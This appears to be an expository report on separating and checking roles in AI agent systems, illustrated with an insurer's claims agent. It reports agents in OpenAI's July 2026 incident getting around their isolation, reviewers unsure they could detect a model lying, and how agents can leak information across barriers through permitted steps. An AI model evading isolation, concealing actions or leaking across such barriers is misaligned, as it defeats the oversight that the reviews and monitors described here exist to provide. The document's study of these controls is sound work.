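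The 52% is 381 of 733 documents, which came from 167 of the tasks. "Fabricated" meant only that at least one claim lacked support in the sources. Six drafts in a row were judged fabricated because they described the system's own features, some of which existed but were missing from the documentation. In another task, the Composer wrote that the source didn't suit the assignment and asked for clarification, and the Corroborator rejected that response as fabricated too. Random verdicts would also split almost evenly, so the split alone does not show genuine quality control, as Waites takes it to. Waites did not compare the verdicts with those of human experts.

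The 79% comes from 98 tasks, in which the average score rose by about 25 points. The scores were almost bound to rise, because the Composer revised each draft to satisfy the Critic, the Critic marked the result, and the process was designed to continue until the mark reached 85. Percentages also exaggerate improvements from a low starting score. A rise from 60 to 85 is a gain of 42%, while a rise from 28 to 92 is a gain of 229%. Because the Critic couldn't see the sources, a higher score is not evidence that a document is more accurate.

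The rise from 28 to 92 happened in one of Waites's cases. The user asked for a summary of a literature review, but the source was only a list of search results with titles, authors and snippets. The Composer invented themes in its first draft, and the Corroborator rejected it. After the rejected request for clarification, the Composer listed the papers in its third draft, which passed the fact-check but scored only 28 from the Critic. In the fourth draft, the Composer refused to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives, which scored 85. A more developed refusal scored 92.

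Waites writes that nobody had instructed or individually incentivised the agents to behave this way. The paper's appendix weakens that claim, because the Composer's instructions forbid fabrication and all the agents were told to acknowledge uncertainty. The Critic's scores also rewarded refusal. Waites acknowledges that the system was also reading theories about well-designed institutions while it worked, which further complicates the explanation. An earlier case without that reading showed a similar progression, but it doesn't isolate the cause either.

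The study had no controlled comparison, and Waites says that its results are not definitive evidence. Waites proposes two further experiments. In the first, a single agent would draft and check its own work on the same tasks, which would test whether separation helped. In the second, the Critic would be able to open the sources but would have instructions not to, which would test whether enforcing the limit in code matters.

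The system also drafted the paper about itself from its own source code and Waites's notes, and the 474 tasks include that work. Waites directed the drafting, corrected errors and disclosed the arrangement at the start of the paper. Even so, the same software was the study's subject, main writer and fact-checker. The study shows that a designer can build these roles easily and that a fact-checker with the sources will raise many objections, but not that keeping the sources from the Critic improved anything.

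### Limits in code and limits in rules

Waites also argues that software can withhold information more firmly than human organisations can. A bank can forbid its advisers to talk to its traders, and a journal can ask reviewers not to guess who wrote an anonymous paper, but people can break these rules. The Critic has no function for retrieving source documents, so it can't open them even if told to.

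This is useful and correct, within limits. A sentence hidden in a claimant's document might cause the insurer's checker to ignore a rule, but it can't give the checker a function that the engineers left out.

Human organisations also block access to information, as well as making rules against looking at it. Patients in a drug trial can't tell the medicine from the placebo because the pills look the same. The useful comparison is therefore between blocking access and giving an instruction not to look, and either can be applied to an AI agent.

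Even without access to documents, an agent can learn some of what they would reveal. In Waites's system, a draft reaches the Critic only after the Corroborator has accepted it. The agents' common instructions describe how the system is organised, so the Critic could infer that the sources support whatever it is reading, which Waites wanted to keep from it. According to one passage of the paper, the Critic also has a function for listing feedback documents, which include the Corroborator's reports, but a table in the appendix limits the Critic to the draft and the specifications. If a source is well known, the model may remember it from training. The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 tests also got around their isolation.

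The lock also doesn't restrain the system's owner, who can modify the system. Waites says only that the Critic can't reach the sources "through any means short of system modification". The appendix gives a small example of the owner's power over a checker. After personally vouching for some technical details, Waites adds: "The Corroborator need not object to these factual claims about implementation frameworks." A company can't use a note in its accounts to exempt part of them from an outside auditor's checks.

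### When permitted steps add up to a breach

Agents can defeat an information barrier by communicating with each other, even if every access control works. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of a financial institution with an advisory agent and a trading agent. The advisory agent works on clients' confidential deals. The barrier is meant to keep information about those deals out of trading, because anyone who traded on it would have an unfair advantage.

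The breach takes three steps, each of which the institution permits:

1. The advisory agent opens the file on a pending deal.
2. It asks the trading agent to do a task.
3. The trading agent replies, using information it is allowed to see.

The reply may contain information related to the deal, which the advisory agent then holds together with the confidential file. Neither agent has broken its own rules, but information from the two sides of the barrier has mixed. The request can also leak information to the trading agent. If the advisory agent asks about recent trading in one obscure company, the trading agent can guess that somebody may be about to buy that company.

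Ordinary access control asks whether this agent may take this action. Kaptein and colleagues propose a policy that also considers what has already happened:

probability of a violation = *f*(agent, steps so far, proposed next step, state of the organisation).

Access control is the special case in which a policy ignores the steps an agent has already taken. The insurer's claims agent, for instance, may need permission both to read medical reports and to email garages. An email to a garage is normally harmless, but if the agent had just read a driver's medical report, the insurer would want to block the email at least until its contents had been checked. Kaptein and colleagues ran no experiments, so they can't estimate how many breaches a policy that considers earlier steps would catch or how many harmless emails it would delay.

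Enforcing the barrier also requires a person or program that can see what both agents have done, and this monitor has wider access than either side. The insurer can limit the danger by letting its monitor block actions but not take any itself. But when the two agents belong to different companies, neither company is likely to show its confidential records to the other's monitor, so they would need a third party that both trust.

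### Splitting information to discourage bribery

Someone whose role gives them access to all the information is also a good target for a bribe. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) used a mathematical model to study self-interested regulators who might help the company they regulate by hiding what they know about it. In such a model, the government has to make honesty at least as profitable for regulators as collusion, a condition economists call collusion-proofness. Laffont and Martimort found that this condition can be easier to meet when the government splits the regulatory tasks, and the means of monitoring the company, among several regulators.

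In a simplified example, a garage has padded a repair bill, and either a photograph of the small dent or an invoice from the parts supplier could expose it. The insurer will cut the bill by $600 if one of them comes to light, and by $800 in total if both do.

If one inspector holds both pieces of evidence, the garage would pay up to $800 for the inspector's silence. To be sure of outbidding the garage, the insurer must offer at least $800 for the evidence.

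Now suppose two inspectors hold one piece each, and neither knows whether the other has reported. Hiding the photograph is worth $600 to the garage if the invoice stays hidden, but only $200 if the invoice has come out. If the inspector with the photograph wants a bribe the garage will accept in either case, he or she can't demand more than $200. The same is true of the inspector with the invoice, so the insurer needs to offer each of them only $200, or $400 in all.

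An inspector could gamble by demanding $600, hoping that the other inspector had found nothing. But if the garage refused, it could report the inspector who made the demand. Laffont and Martimort rule out such gambles by assuming that regulators make only "safe" offers, which the company accepts whatever its circumstances. Their result holds under different assumptions about the company's preferences and the order of events, but only if the offers are safe.

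The saving also depends on each inspector not knowing what the other knows. If they compare notes and bargain together, the garage is again in effect dealing with one inspector who has $800 worth of evidence. Two employees who share an office may find this easier than two firms that don't know each other's names. Modules of the insurer's software gain nothing from a bribe, so the model gives the insurer no reason to split a module.

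If the inspectors were honest, splitting the evidence between them could only make their work harder, because it might leave each with enough to suspect something but not enough to prove it. The insurer should therefore split the evidence only where it is more worried about corruption than about missing a pattern.

### Two reviews of AI companies

The conflict between knowledge and independence is especially severe at AI companies, because they keep much of the evidence about their models secret. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some of it could help malicious people, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Instead of releasing the evidence, a company can let a few outsiders see it and publish their conclusions. Two reviews in 2026 were done this way, on very different terms.

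After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI invited in two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and a Redwood Research researcher under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In October, three METR researchers assessed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. They call their work "relatively lightweight" because they had only Anthropic's report to work from (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

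| | OpenAI incident, August 2026 | Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewers saw | About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, over 70,000 messages and files, and nine OpenAI researchers in person | The internal version of the report |
| What they could not examine | The main model involved, and OpenAI's data systems directly | The evidence behind the report |
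| What the public did not see | All but thirty quotations of raw reasoning, some figures, and details of how OpenAI trained and used the main model | Examples that were only in the internal version |
| The company's power over the text | It could redact non-public information | It could redact any part or veto publication |

#### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on what its staff gave them. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 records, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers pointed out that this set was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 records from a much simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. This second set overlapped with the first.

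The reviewers then tested the larger set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, although parts of many records were missing.

The insurer's auditor could use the same method to check the list of paid claims, by drawing 100 payments at random from the bank statements and looking for each on the list. If 3% of payments were missing from the list, the chance of finding all 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding all 100 would therefore be fairly good evidence that the list was almost complete.

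Wijk and colleagues had the records, but there was far too much for three people to read. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the incident, and used about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. The agents made mistakes that the reviewers didn't notice for some time. The reviewers found no case of the model lying to them but were not confident that they would have detected one. Because they relied on OpenAI's model and credit, they were less independent of the company than one might assume from their having a different employer.

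They had also agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions on matters such as which models took part, what instructions the agents had and whether the agents tried to conceal their actions. This let them describe in detail what the agents did and the reasons the agents gave. They had no mandate to examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate.

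Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from the credits, and report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. But they say they worried that their investigation might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls while drafting the report and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. This is unusually direct evidence that a reviewer's need for access can put pressure on what the reviewer writes.

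#### The review of Anthropic's report

Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's report to read, so they could judge whether its argument followed from its evidence, but not whether the evidence was complete. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

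The internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was also the company's own account, but it contained examples missing from the public version. These led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The report also includes a review in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, critiques the risk assessment. Claude could be a perceptive critic, but Anthropic controls both the model and what it reads.

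Anthropic made no redactions to the October review, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks before publication. An unused veto still matters, because the public sees only the published reviews and can't tell how many critical ones a company has blocked. METR obtained better terms for its next review of Anthropic, in November. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

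The reviewers also had a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. The October review had covered a different part of the report, so we can't attribute this disagreement to the better access.

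### How much access an outsider should have

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, and it says they should have expertise, hold no Anthropic shares and be independent of the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared the arrangement to the supervisors that banking regulators sometimes place inside banks.

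*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to stand aside.

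The objection about authority is convincing, because a bank can't remove its supervisor after a critical report, but Anthropic could end METR's access. The objection about social ties is serious too. But the October review, published a month after Gyges's article, was fairly harsh, which suggests that reviewers with such ties can still publish criticism. We can't tell from it what they might have written without those ties.

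Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators who went to OpenAI, has a different worry. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on judgements that outsiders can't inspect. AI companies don't yet make standard safety claims that an auditor could simply confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. If two reviewers with secret evidence disagreed, other researchers could not work out which was right.

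The insurer's auditor has an easier job, because the policy largely defines what counts as a bad payment. The auditor could publish the method, the error rate and a description of anything the insurer withheld, but not any customer's medical report. Other auditors could then criticise the method without seeing the claims.

The insurer's contract with the audit firm, or a regulator's rule, could also give the auditor a right to draw its own sample from the bank records, so that access wouldn't depend on the claims manager's goodwill. To keep friendships from forming, a regulator could copy Gujarat's rule and make each audit firm leave after three years. The insurer would lose some useful scrutiny each time, because the new firm would have to learn which parts of the policy database were out of date.

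## Verification burden as a reason to separate roles

An auditor with full access to the insurer's records still has to work through them, and somebody has to pay for that work. Armesto and Kolb's last guide, verification burden, concerns this effort. They give no formula for it, but a simple one covers a whole system:

burden = effort per check × number of checks + cost of keeping evidence.

Suppose a reviewer costs the insurer $50 an hour and needs six minutes to examine a payment carefully, so each check costs $5. Examining all 9,550 daily payments would cost $47,750. Keeping the photographs, the policy wording and a record of the agent's steps might cost another 20 cents for each of the 10,000 claims, or $2,000. The 50 bad payments cost the insurer $100,000 a day, so full review would pay for itself only if reviewers caught at least about half of them.

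About one payment in 191 is bad, so even a perfect check of an ordinary $2,000 claim saves the insurer only about $10.50 on average. A $300 inspection by a specialist costs far more than that. If a claim has a one-in-five chance of being bad, however, the same inspection could save $400 on average.

### Cheap checks and expensive ones

AI agents have improved fastest at writing software, partly because a program can check the result and errors show up quickly. Reid and colleagues contrast this with law, where a qualified practitioner has to assess the work, and with long-term planning, where there is no correct answer to compare a plan with.

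One insurance claim can require both kinds of check. Ordinary code can test whether the policy had expired and whether the items on an invoice add up to the total. If those tests cost $10,000 to write and ran on every claim for a year, they would cost about a quarter of a cent per claim. But if a driver disputes whether a dent came from this collision or an earlier one, an experienced assessor has to look at the car, and the cost per inspection stays about the same however many are done.

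Tests make code easier to check, but they only cover the faults that somebody thought to test for. A program can pass them all and still be hard to maintain, or do something the customer never wanted.

### Who can stand behind an output

The cost of checking a result doesn't determine who must answer for it. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, consider cost and responsibility together. They start with companies that sell specialised AI tools to professions such as law and accounting. General-purpose agents can now find these tools and combine them for a customer, which makes it cheaper to buy work in pieces from outside suppliers. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because using markets is costly, and economists since then would expect this change to increase outsourcing.

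Hydari and Muzaffar argue that this shift can move the interface boundary, where users start tasks and software routes the work, without moving the accountability boundary, where responsibility, evidence, review and sign-off are located. Whether the accountability boundary can move depends on how much effort verification takes and how far one party can transfer responsibility to another. Responsibility may not be transferable even when the work has been verified. For example, a lawyer who has confirmed every citation in a brief still has to answer for the brief.

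Their theory predicts three arrangements, which would apply to the insurer as follows:

| Conditions | Predicted arrangement | Insurance example |
|---|---|---|
| Checks are cheap and responsibility can move | Component: an outside supplier can provide the work | Reading the amounts on a repair invoice |
| Checks are costly, or responsibility can't move | Integrated: the party that must answer for the output controls the evidence, review and sign-off | Refusing a claim for fraud |
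| The work includes parts of both kinds | Dual-track: suppliers provide the separable parts, and the core stays integrated | Buying a fraud score but deciding internally whether to refuse |

Extracting data from documents is their clearest case for a component. The customer can compare the extracted figures with the original document, and the supplier can guarantee a level of accuracy or redo faulty work. If a supplier promised the insurer that 99% of invoice amounts would be right, a random sample of 200 should contain about two errors. A supplier meeting that standard would produce eight or more errors in only about one sample in a thousand, so the insurer could enforce the promise with little checking.

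Audit sign-off is at the other extreme. AI can retrieve invoices, flag anomalies and draft documents, but the auditor's conclusion also depends on the quality of the evidence and on judging which errors are large enough to matter. American audit standards require documentation that supports the conclusion. An audit firm could use another company's anomaly detector, but it would have to keep control of the records and the signature.

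These boundaries can move. Certification, warranties and insurance can reduce the customer's burden of checking or make responsibility easier to transfer. A scandal can have the opposite effect by revealing that a check people thought was easy had been missing the important errors.

Armesto and Kolb treat a difference in verification burden as a reason to separate roles, whereas Hydari and Muzaffar treat a high burden as a reason to keep evidence, review and sign-off under the control of whoever must defend the output. The two positions are compatible because that party can still assign the review to someone other than the person or agent that did the work. The insurer can therefore separate its checker from its claims agent, as long as it doesn't separate the checker from the evidence.

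The theory is plausible, but nobody has tested it. Hydari and Muzaffar apply it to six cases chosen for contrast, which they call illustrations, not empirical tests. They rated each case's verification cost themselves and then stated which arrangement the theory predicts, so the cases can't show how often real companies behave this way. They also set no threshold for a "high" cost. They do suggest measures researchers could use, such as the expert time each check takes and the liability clauses in suppliers' contracts.

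### Rule debt

Companies can also create checking work later by giving agents informal instructions. For example, a claims manager might tell the agent, in plain English, to refer any bill above $3,000 from an unfamiliar garage to a person. The instruction works immediately, but it has no official owner, version history or test. If the insurer later lowers the limit to $2,500 in its written policy, the agent will keep using $3,000 until somebody remembers to update the instruction.

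Hydari and Muzaffar call the accumulated work of finding, testing and reconciling such instructions "rule debt". The term is modelled on "technical debt", the future repairs that programmers create by taking shortcuts. If twelve teams each wrote 20 instructions, the insurer would have 240 to compare with its policy. It might also have to check 28,680 pairs of instructions for contradictions.

They expect rule debt to build up fastest when a company outsources work that it remains responsible for, though this prediction is also untested. If the insurer's rules were scattered through a vendor's agent, the insurer would still have to explain each refusal but might not know which rule had produced it. The insurer can remedy this with little effort if it starts early, by treating each instruction as part of its policy, with an owner, a dated history and a test.

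### A ceiling on delegated authority

A stricter view is that a company shouldn't give an AI system any authority whose use it can't later account for. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, defines a "verifiability gap" for each decision:

gap = verification required − verification the institution can still provide,

or zero if the institution can provide enough. The requirement rises as a system goes from assisting people to recommending decisions, acting with approval and acting alone. A credit agent that summarises an application leaves the lender little to defend, but the same agent with the power to refuse a loan leaves it much more.

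Han infers that an institution's capacity to verify decisions sets an authority ceiling, a limit on the authority it can defensibly delegate, however capable the system is. An institution that lacks enough of this capacity can restrict what the system does alone, record the system's reasons more faithfully, or preserve the software and data needed to rerun a decision. The insurer might let its agent pay claims alone but only recommend refusals, because customers rarely ask why a claim was paid. Reviewing the agent's refusals, about 450 a day at six minutes each, would take 45 of the 80 hours that ten reviewers work.

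Han also measures the gap in bits of information. Suppose the agent refuses claims for four equally common reasons. Recording which one applied takes two bits, so if the insurer records only that a claim was refused, its gap is two bits. Han acknowledges that the measure counts how much information an institution stores, not whether the information is relevant. Two bits about the colour of the car would close the measured gap without explaining the refusal.

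A later model update can also make a decision harder to verify. In one of Han's experiments with real credit data, a routine model update moved an applicant's score by only 0.0092, which was enough to cross the lender's threshold. An auditor with only the updated model could not have reproduced the original refusal. An insurer that rents its model may be unable to prevent such updates, so it should review the agent's authority whenever the model changes, as well as on a fixed date.

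Dividing the work among more roles makes this harder, because each handoff needs its own record. If every claim passed through five handoffs, and each handoff had an independent 1% chance of losing its record, about 4.9% of claims, or 490 a day, would lack a complete history. Keeping every record also takes storage and time and reduces flexibility, a burden Han calls the verifiability tax.

Han's four studies show several ways institutions can lose the ability to reproduce decisions. None measures how much authority institutions grant, so the ceiling is still a proposition. Han's standard may also be stricter than the one we apply to people. A human underwriter can't rerun last year's decision either, although an auditor can question the underwriter about it.

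### What happened when output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company that kept increasing its output while reducing the share of work that people examined. Read as a description of behaviour, the authority ceiling implies instead that companies will stop delegating when they can no longer check the results.

In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling each engineer's completed pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it joins the product. He and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

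The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The pull requests were also larger, with the median rising from 35 changed lines to 61. The company relied increasingly on automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
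| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

The reviewers were doing at least as much work as before. On these figures, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, but the number without one roughly quadrupled.

The company didn't undo a larger share of its changes, and developers didn't make unusually many bug fixes after AI-written changes. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects that nobody has reported and code that will be hard to maintain. They also didn't compare human and automated review on the same changes. The automated reviewers may have replaced people successfully, or human review may never have prevented many of the faults that lead a company to undo a change.

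The results come from one company with unlimited budgets for AI coding tools, but there is similar evidence elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People typically reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for it. Among people who operated fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, to below 30%. How much code each person produces may therefore matter more than whether AI wrote it.

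### Who does the checking under EU law

Legislators can decide who must verify a system instead of leaving that decision to companies. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to undergo a conformity assessment, which checks whether they meet the Act's requirements. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, either performs the assessment itself or involves a notified body, an outside organisation that the authorities have designated for this work.

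A provider that assesses its own system follows a procedure called internal control. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements and checks its design process.

The choice of assessor depends on the type of system:

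- **Biometric systems**, such as those that recognise faces at a distance. The European Commission's *Article 43* explains that a provider can choose between internal control and a notified body if it has applied the official technical standards. If it hasn't applied them fully, it must use a notified body.
- **Other listed high-risk uses**, such as hiring and credit scoring. The provider uses internal control, with no notified body.
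- **AI in regulated products**, such as medical devices. The manufacturer follows the procedure in the law for that product. If that law allows self-assessment for manufacturers that apply official standards, the manufacturer must also have applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

These rules are not yet fully in effect because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements will apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses, including biometrics, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The article on conformity assessment is in a part of the Act that began to apply on August 2, 2026, but the requirements an assessor would test against don't apply yet.

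For biometrics and products, the law is partly consistent with Hydari and Muzaffar's reasoning. An agreed standard makes a system easier to check, and the law more readily lets the provider check it when there is one. For hiring and credit scoring, the law lets providers assess their own systems even without a standard, although it's hard to verify that a hiring system treats applicants fairly. The Act's list includes pricing life and health insurance for individuals, so the provider of such a system would assess it alone. The list doesn't include handling motor claims.

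The European Union said it postponed the requirements because standards and national assessment arrangements were late. Companies can go on selling the systems in the meantime. By Han's reasoning, they should instead have limited what these systems could do until somebody was ready to check them.

### Does a separate checker only move the burden?

If the insurer hires an outside firm to examine payments, the firm's reviewers also need about six minutes per payment. The insurer has moved the work and probably increased it, since both companies must now store the evidence and someone must transfer it between them. The objection is correct unless the checker has an easier task, better evidence or better incentives than the original worker.

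The arithmetic puzzles that Kim and colleagues gave their reasoning model take some searching to solve, but anyone can check an answer in seconds. A disputed dent is harder to check, because a second assessor has to inspect the car just as the first one did. The insurer can sometimes make checking easier by requiring the agent to quote the relevant clause and mark the relevant part of the photograph. If this cut a review from six minutes to two, ten reviewers could examine 2,400 claims a day instead of 800, but they might miss whatever the agent left out. All of this is a reason to have a checking role, but not to give it to another company.

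A separate checker with better evidence, such as the garage's bills to other insurers, may recognise fraud that the claims agent couldn't. But if the agent could safely see the same evidence, it would be cheaper to show it to the agent. A separate checker is worthwhile when there is a reason to keep the evidence from the agent, or when the other insurers will share it only with an independent body.

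The strongest reason to pay for a separate organisation is that it can have better incentives. A claims department that has to meet a speed target may approve doubtful payments even when it has the evidence to stop them. An outside firm might refuse them, provided the department doesn't choose the firm and the fee covers the work, which it generally didn't for the auditors in Gujarat. Better incentives also make checking more expensive, because the firm has to do the work properly.

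The software company's automated reviewers reduced the burden of checking code, but the data from He and colleagues don't show whether the reviewers had better evidence than the AI tools that wrote the code, or whether they missed the same mistakes as those tools.

The insurer still has to justify its refusals to customers, whoever does the checking. If an outside firm reviewed a refusal and kept the only record of the reasons, the insurer could lose a case it should have won. Its contract should therefore require the firm to hand over the evidence for each decision, even after the contract ends.

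## When a second checker adds little

A second checker is useful only when it catches mistakes the first one misses. Armesto and Kolb conjectured that separating roles might reduce the mistakes checkers share, but they reported no test of this. Other researchers have found that language models go wrong on the same cases far more often than they would by chance.

### A formula for false agreement

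False agreement occurs when two checkers both accept the same false claim. Neither objects, so anyone relying on them sees only that they agree. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate its rate as

FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the checkers' error rates, the share of false claims that each wrongly accepts. Their product is the overlap expected by chance. The rest of the formula adds the overlap that arises because some claims tend to fool both checkers. It depends on *ρ*, the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they make exactly the same mistakes. Each square root is the standard deviation of one checker's errors, and multiplying *ρ* by both converts it into a share of claims.

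Suppose the insurer adds a second checker and pays a claim only if both checkers approve it. Each checker misses 10% of the 500 claims it should refuse each day. The first term is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, which is five wrongly paid claims a day. Each square root is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so a correlation of 0.36 adds 0.36 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 3.24%. That is about 16 more claims a day, for a total of about 21.

| Second checker's error rate | Correlation | Bad payments a day | Loss a day |
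|---|---|---|---|
| No second checker | – | 50 | $100,000 |
| 10% | 0 | 5 | $10,000 |
| 10% | 0.26 | About 17 | About $33,000 |
| 10% | 0.36 | About 21 | About $42,000 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 41 | $82,000 |
| 5% | 0.36 | About 14 | About $29,000 |

At a correlation of 0.36, the second checker catches 90% of all bad claims but only about 58% of those the first one missed. So a checker that does well when tested alone can be disappointing behind another one.

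Making the second checker more accurate can help more than making its errors less like the first's. Lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 stops four or five more bad payments a day, while halving the second checker's error rate stops about seven. The insurer would have to lower the correlation to about 0.21 to get the same result without improving accuracy. Greater accuracy also limits the number of shared errors, because two checkers can't share more errors than the better one makes. If the second checker misses 5% of bad claims, no more than 25 a day can get past both.

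*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from a single model, and 0.42 between answers from different models of similar accuracy. If the correlation were also 0.80 for claims, asking the same model again would stop only nine of the 50 bad payments. New instructions might lower the correlation somewhat, since Chen's repeated answers were all to the same question.

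Nine payments are still worth $18,000 a day, probably much more than the second call would cost. The greater danger is that managers assume the errors are independent and so expect to lose only $10,000 a day. They might then dismiss their human reviewers, when the actual loss was $82,000 a day.

A second checker also refuses some valid claims. If each checker wrongly refused 1% of the 9,500 valid claims, one checker would refuse 95 a day. Two with independent errors would refuse 189 between them, and two whose errors had a correlation of 0.36 would refuse about 155. The correlation therefore reduces the number of valid claims refused, but also the number of bad claims stopped.

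### Fifteen models judging the same statements

The correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 come from Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 models with public weights on five datasets. The 15 came from five families of related models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and the largest was more than 200 times the size of the smallest. The models judged whether statements were true, in material ranging from simple facts and popular misconceptions to film reviews. The tests gave 498 combinations of two models and a dataset.

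The researchers read each model's verdict from the probability it gave to answering "yes". They also read it with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect from the model's internal activity whether a statement is true. They built two kinds of probe, and the 0.36 and 0.26 come from one of them.

Probes reduced false agreement because they were more accurate than the models' text answers. After the text answers were adjusted so that the two methods gave "yes" equally often, pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of false statements by text and 9.1% by the first kind of probe. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the text answers.

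Choosing models from different families had the opposite effect, lowering the correlation but hardly changing the result:

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, first probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, first probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Correlation, second probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, second probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Part of the explanation is that two families had only one model each. Those two models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, mixed pairs did about one percentage point better than same-family pairs with the first probe and equally well with the second.

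In the insurer's case, the same change in correlation cuts false agreement from 4.2% to 3.3% of bad claims. Even this small drop saves about $9,000 a day. But false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% depending on the pair, so the insurer would gain far more from testing several pairs on its own claims than from buying two brands without testing them.

To run that test, it could give both checkers 500 old claims that investigators have since shown to be bad, and count how many each accepts and how many both accept. These claims are biased towards frauds that somebody detected, so the true overlap could be larger.

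Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They pair each statement with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both, they share an error, so their rate of false agreement is at least the rate at which this happens. The insurer could ask each checker, in separate sessions, whether the policy covers a loss and whether it excludes the loss.

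This method can't detect when two checkers consistently give the same false answer. Adjusted for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the share of false agreements it caught in their text answers ranged from 30% to 78%, depending on the dataset. A model trained to be consistent would contradict itself less often, so the method would catch fewer.

The study's main limitation is that both models judged fixed statements. In the insurer's system, the checker would review another model's decision, perhaps along with that model's explanation. Gorbett and colleagues think errors may be more correlated in that setting.

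### Different companies, similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. In one set of results, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

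These percentages can't replace *ρ* in the formula. They measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, whereas *ρ* measures whether they tend to be wrong on the same questions. If the only choices are to pay or refuse, two checkers that are both wrong always agree.

Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two. An insurer and its auditor could easily choose such a pair and believe they were getting two independent opinions.

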